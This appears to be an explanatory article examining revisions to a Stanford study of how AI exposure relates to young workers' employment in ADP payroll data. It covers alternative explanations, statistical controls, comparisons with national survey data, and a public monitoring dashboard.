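Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran the same regression on ADP's records and got the opposite result. The table shows the change in the junior share of new hires since 2019, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
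| AI exposure, alone | −0.48 | −0.76 | −0.81 | −1.06 |
| Remote work, alone | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| AI exposure, with remote work included | −0.64 | −0.98 | −0.85 | −1.52 |
| Remote work, with AI exposure included | +0.20 | +0.28 | +0.05 | +0.59 |

All the AI estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level, while none of the remote-work estimates are. But the joint regression also gives an AI estimate of −0.59 for 2018, about the same as for 2022. The junior share in exposed occupations had already moved by a similar amount between 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT or the pandemic, so only the estimates for years after 2022 are clearly distinguishable from earlier variation.

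In an appendix, the Stanford researchers attribute the conflicting results to the different samples. ADP's records cover established American employers, whereas the résumé data cover four countries and depend largely on people who keep a LinkedIn profile. Elsewhere in the revision, they mention that the résumé provider, Revelio Labs, classifies seniority from job titles and previous employment, while the ADP replication uses age. A 40-year-old who retrains and takes a first programming job may be junior only by Revelio's definition, and a 25-year-old in a senior post only by age. Because the replication changed both the sample and the definition of "junior", it cannot show which change reversed the result.

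The occupation-level estimate tests the remote-work explanation separately, because it measures employment rather than the junior share of hiring. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure reduced the gap from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Controlling instead for a simpler classification of which jobs people can do from home reduced it to 17.3. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked only at jobs that people generally cannot do from home, young workers' employment still grew more slowly in the more AI-exposed occupations, which include bank tellers and receptionists. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole employment gap in ADP's records, even if it explains much of the fall in junior hiring in the résumé data.

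Remote work and AI may also have worked together. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in his newsletter Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming suggested that the pandemic had split junior office jobs into routine tasks that a machine could handle. If so, some of the estimated effect of remote work could have come through AI, and controlling for remote work would hide AI's contribution.

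### A general hiring slowdown

William Rodgers and A. L. Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in 2026, attributed young people's difficulties to a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. Employers were recruiting fewer people but also losing fewer, so workers who already had jobs were fairly safe while people looking for their first job struggled to find one. This explanation resembles the Google economists' ageing argument but does not depend on interest rates being the cause.

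Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that such a slowdown could hit AI-exposed occupations harder. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, whereas many people in less exposed jobs are already working by then. In a made-up example, two occupations each have 100 young workers, and 50 in each leave the age group or the job every year. The exposed occupation replaces them with 50 new hires, while the less exposed one needs only 30 because 20 people already working in it turn 22. If both cut hiring by a fifth, the exposed occupation falls to 90 young workers and the other to 94, even though employers in neither have used AI or treated their recruits differently.

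To check whether this explained their result, the Stanford researchers looked at groups in which the timing of entry should matter less. They found a similar divergence between more and less exposed occupations in jobs where few workers have degrees, and also among workers aged 18 to 21, though that second sample was smaller and its employment more volatile. Differences in when people start work therefore probably don't fully explain the result. But the researchers did not estimate how large a gap the general slowdown would have produced by itself, so some of the 17.9 points may still come from it.

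## The August 2026 revision

A year after the first version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues changed both their headline number and the order of their claims. The findings in the November 2025 abstract had begun with the 16% relative decline. The August 2026 revision began instead with "no evidence of widespread, economy-wide job displacement". Employment across all ages in the ADP sample had grown about 6% since November 2022, and about 4% in the most exposed quintile. The firms in the sample grow faster than average, so these rates are a poor guide to the whole economy. But the Budget Lab at Yale, using the national household survey, also found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

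The researchers now describe their six facts as early, descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates. In their discussion, they still describe the results as consistent with AI having begun to affect entry-level employment.

### The kept-pace gap

The new headline compares young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations with the level it would have reached by growing as fast as in less exposed ones. It is 19% short of that level. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell about 11% in quintiles 4 and 5 and grew about 10% in quintiles 1 to 3. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. Had their number also grown 10%, there would have been 110:

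0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, or 19% fewer.

The fall in employment is therefore 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs. Across all occupations, young workers' employment fell only 1.9%. Workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles gained about 10%, similar to their growth elsewhere. Five alternative exposure scores give similar results, with young workers' employment in the top quintile falling by between 10% and 13%.

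The calculation assumes that young workers' employment in exposed jobs would otherwise have grown at the same rate as in less exposed jobs. It can also double-count people who take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. Suppose a more exposed and a less exposed group of occupations would each have employed 100 young people, but five of them work in the less exposed group instead of the more exposed one. The more exposed group then has 95 workers and the other has 105, so the calculation shows a shortfall of nearly 10%, although total employment is unchanged.

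By the same measure, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 15% in the July 2025 data. They reported a 6% fall in exposed employment at the time, which implies that less exposed employment had grown by about 11% by then (0.94 / 0.85 = 1.106). It had grown by about 10% in June 2026, so nearly all the widening comes from further losses in exposed jobs. Changes in data processing may account for some of those losses, but the gap also widened within the revised data. Quintile 5 trailed quintile 1 by 13.2 points when the researchers compared annual averages for 2022 and 2024, and by about 20.5 points by mid-2026.

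### New data processing and a weaker firm-controlled estimate

The researchers made two changes to how they process ADP's records. They improved the matching of ADP's occupation codes to outside data such as the exposure scores. They also filled in missing codes from each worker's history, using the most recent known code or, if there was no earlier code, the next one. Someone who appears as an accountant in February but has no job title in March now counts as an accountant in March.

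Headcounts still moved in the same direction after these changes, but the size of the decline depends on the method. Among young workers in quintile 5, employment in June 2026 was 8% below its November 2022 level with no codes filled in, 7% below when the researchers filled in missing codes using only earlier ones, and 12% below when they also used later ones, as they prefer. Using later codes may create some of the difference. A worker without a code in 2022 has had years to acquire one, while someone hired without a job title in June 2026 has not, so the method may add more people to the start of the series than to the end. This is an inference from how the method works, not a finding by the researchers. Any such effect would lower measured growth in every quintile, so it may affect the 11% fall more than the 19% gap.

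The share of workers without a code also jumped in September and October 2025. The November 2025 version used data through September, so the jump may have affected its 16% estimate.

The firm-controlled estimate, which compares exposure quintiles within the same firm, was more sensitive than the headcounts. The table shows the results for workers aged 22 to 25 relative to quintile 1, in log points. A worker-month is one worker employed for one month, and the conditions in the first four rows also require at least 10 workers of that age in every month.

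| Firms included | Data end | Quintile 5 | Quintile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 worker-months per quintile, original processing | July 2025 | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| The same conditions, new processing | June 2026 | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| At least 50 worker-months per quintile | June 2026 | −6 (not significant) | −12 (significant) |
| At least 10 worker-months per quintile | June 2026 | −7 | −11 |
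| At least one worker in each month and each quintile | June 2026 | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The revised estimate comparable to the original 13% is therefore a relative decline of about 5%, which is not statistically significant. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of roughly 15 log points to a rise of about 4. The original estimate lies inside that range, so the new one does not rule out a decline. The new estimate reflects both the new processing and eleven more months of data, although the researchers attribute the sensitivity to the processing.

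Under the loosest conditions, which admit many more firms, the quintile 5 estimate is statistically significant but still well below the original. The quintile 4 estimate stays between 10 and 13 log points throughout. This pattern fits poorly with an explanation based on AI exposure, which would normally predict the larger decline in quintile 5. Quintile 5 includes software developers and customer service representatives, while the largest occupations in quintile 4 include sales managers, general managers and production supervisors.

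Without firm controls, quintile 5 fell 19.3 percentage points behind quintile 1, far more than the 5 to 7 log points within firms. The two regressions cover different firms and weight workers differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Young people in the most exposed jobs may also have been more likely to work at firms that grew slowly for reasons unrelated to AI. But firm controls can also remove some of AI's effect. If a call-centre company lost clients to chatbots and cut recruitment in every department, the controls would exclude that cut from the estimated effect of AI.

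The researchers say they now emphasise the kept-pace gap because it "requires no modeling choices". It is easier to understand, but it does not adjust for differences between employers. The three headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19% are also not a single rising series, though they look like one. The kept-pace gap rose from 15% to 19%, while the firm-controlled decline in quintile 5 shrank by more than half under the original conditions. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledged that this sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

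### The education control

Controlling for education weakens the occupation-level estimate more than any other single control. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree, the gap between quintiles 5 and 1 fell from 17.9 to 9.1 percentage points, which is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Among firms present since 2021, the gap fell from 19.3 to 5.9 points and was no longer significant. When they also added the interest-rate and remote-work measures, the gaps in the two samples were 8.0 and 5.1 points, and neither was significant.

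Whether this counts against an AI effect depends on why education matters. If the pandemic disrupted university teaching and employers became warier of new graduates, occupations that hire graduates would lose young workers. Those occupations also have high exposure scores, so the loss would look like an effect of AI, and controlling for education would rightly remove it. But if AI is good at the work people learn to do at university, a high share of graduates would help identify the jobs AI can do, and the control would remove part of AI's effect.

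The regression cannot distinguish between these possibilities, partly because no occupation in quintile 1 has a college share above 35%. That leaves no graduate occupations with very low exposure to compare with accountancy or programming. The researchers treat the estimates with and without the control as two ends of a range.

They also split occupations by education. In occupations where at least 70% of workers had degrees, young workers' employment fell overall, but AI exposure made little difference, as one would expect from a general slump in graduate hiring. In those where no more than 30% had degrees, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and this gap extended to workers as old as 30. A slump in graduate hiring would not easily explain the gap.

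### Comparisons with national data

The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, shows a much smaller gap than ADP's records. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment growth was 2.2 percentage points lower in quintile 5 than in quintile 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. The corresponding ADP gap was 13.2 points. When the researchers limited the survey sample to full-time civilian employees, to match ADP's workers more closely, the gap was 1.9 points.

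The disagreement varies by sector. The next table shows growth in quintile 5 minus growth in quintile 1, in percentage points, with the survey limited to full-time employees.

| Sector | American Community Survey | ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods production | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 | −7.4 |
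| Leisure and other services | −1.5 | −8.0 |

The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, although the survey's confidence interval is wide, from −35.3 to −7.2. Those services employ 34% of the young workers in ADP's sample but 22% of those in the survey. Education, health and public administration, where the sources disagree most, account for 16% and 24%. ADP's sample therefore gives more weight than the survey does to the sector with the steepest decline.

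Some of the disagreement may come from a change in the survey's weights. The Census Bureau weights each respondent by the number of people that person represents. In 2024, it revised the population totals used to set those weights after improving its estimates of international migration. Suppose the survey included 100 young cleaners in both 2022 and 2024, but each represented 100 people in the first year and 95 in the second. Estimated employment would fall 5%. The Census Bureau advises users to compare percentages and averages between years where possible, but the Stanford study depends on changes in totals.

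The revision of the weights probably narrowed the gap between quintiles. The average weight fell more for young workers in the least exposed jobs, which makes employment growth in those jobs look lower. When the researchers counted respondents without weights, the gap widened from 2.2 to 4.7 points overall and from 1.9 to 4.2 in the full-time sample. In education, health and public administration, the lead of exposed occupations fell from 24.5 to 11.2 points. Unweighted counts are only a rough check, since they also change with how many people answer the survey, but using them still leaves more than three-quarters of the difference between the two sources unexplained.

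Using household survey data, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that recent graduates' unemployment did not spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. These findings do not directly contradict the ADP results, because employment in exposed occupations can fall without raising unemployment if graduates take jobs in less exposed ones.

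A 2026 study by L. C. Tucker for the Census Bureau adds support for the ADP pattern. Tucker used government administrative data that record workers' age and industry, but not their occupation. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, hiring of young people fell in the more exposed industries within each state immediately after ChatGPT appeared, although some of the trends in the adjusted data may have begun earlier. Industry is an imprecise measure of exposure because a software company's cleaners count as exposed, while a hospital's programmers may not.

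### Firms and places that use AI

Comparing employers that use AI with those that do not should measure AI's own effect more accurately than comparing occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that two such studies disagree. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment changed little. Humlum and Vestergaard found age patterns in Denmark similar to those in the Stanford study, but the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged employees to use AI.

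Neither comparison settles the question, because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been planning to hire fewer junior workers. Whether a firm encourages employees to use a chatbot is also a weak measure of how much it has reorganised its work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot match ADP's anonymous firms to data on AI adoption, so they grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of the labour force. Young workers' employment in quintile 5 fell about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest. States with heavy Claude use may also have large technology industries, so a slump in technology hiring could explain part of the pattern.

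### Hiring, separations and pay

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs could fall because employers hire fewer people or because more people leave. The researchers counted a hire whenever someone appeared at a firm who had not been there the month before, and a separation whenever someone from the month before was gone. They added up twelve months of each and divided each total by the number of workers a year earlier.

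Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 across age groups and levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed, so a rise in dismissals or resignations cannot explain the employment gap. Workers changing occupation or aging out of the 22-to-25 group did not explain it either. The gap came from hiring, which fell further in exposed jobs.

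For young people this means fewer openings, with no sign in these data that those already employed are losing their jobs more often. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Hyman and colleagues found tentative signs of higher layoff rates among California graduates in exposed work. Weak hiring also does not establish AI as the cause, since a general slowdown would reduce hiring too. Hiring and separations also affect each other, because a firm needs fewer replacements when fewer people resign.

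Pay has changed much less than employment. The researchers found little difference in the growth of inflation-adjusted base pay between exposure quintiles or age groups. A firm's average salary can rise when it stops hiring low-paid beginners, even if nobody gets a raise, so the researchers looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among stayers, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not specific to the young. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure.

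Young workers' pay in exposed jobs might not fall even if employers wanted fewer of them. Employers may be reluctant to cut salaries in the short run, or AI may be removing simple tasks from some jobs and expert tasks from others, with opposite effects on pay. The data also omit bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which are largest in the highly exposed, well-paid occupations.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

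For the revision, the researchers tested their 2025 suggestion that AI replaces codified knowledge (from books) more readily than tacit knowledge (from experience). According to an appendix, they gave an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, descriptions of 7,514 job titles and asked it to score each from 1 to 10 for reliance on codified knowledge and, separately, on tacit knowledge. They then averaged the scores by occupation and classed each occupation as high or low on each measure. The main text describes the measures differently, as based on required education, work experience and training along with O\*NET data.

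Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that relied heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge. Both results fit the hypothesis, but only the result for older workers remained statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the share of graduates. The codified score overlaps heavily with education, so it leaves open the same question of whether AI or some other problem in the graduate labour market caused the decline.

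The scores also depend on how the researchers defined the two kinds of knowledge for the model. Their instructions list programming and mathematics as codified, and customer service and negotiation as tacit. This classification fits the fall in employment among young developers, but employment has also fallen among young customer service representatives, whose knowledge is classed as tacit.

### The Canaries Dashboard

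In June 2026 Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a public dashboard with ADP that updates the study's main employment series every month. The update of 21 October 2026 probably runs to September, because the dashboard appears to be about a month behind. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* gives these growth rates for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Group | Annual average since November 2022 | Past year |
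|---|---|---|
| Women, quintile 5 | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, quintile 1 | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, quintile 5 | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, quintile 1 | +2.7% | +1.1% |

The fall in exposed employment has accelerated, but young people's employment in the least exposed jobs has weakened even more. As a result, the difference in growth between the quintiles over the past year was about 2 points for women and 4 for men, compared with averages of about 6 and 5 points a year since ChatGPT appeared. Quintile 1 held only 6.4% of the sample's employment in November 2022, so its recent figures may be volatile. The dashboard also drops and adds firms as its five-year window moves forward each month, so some changes between updates come from changes in the mix of employers.
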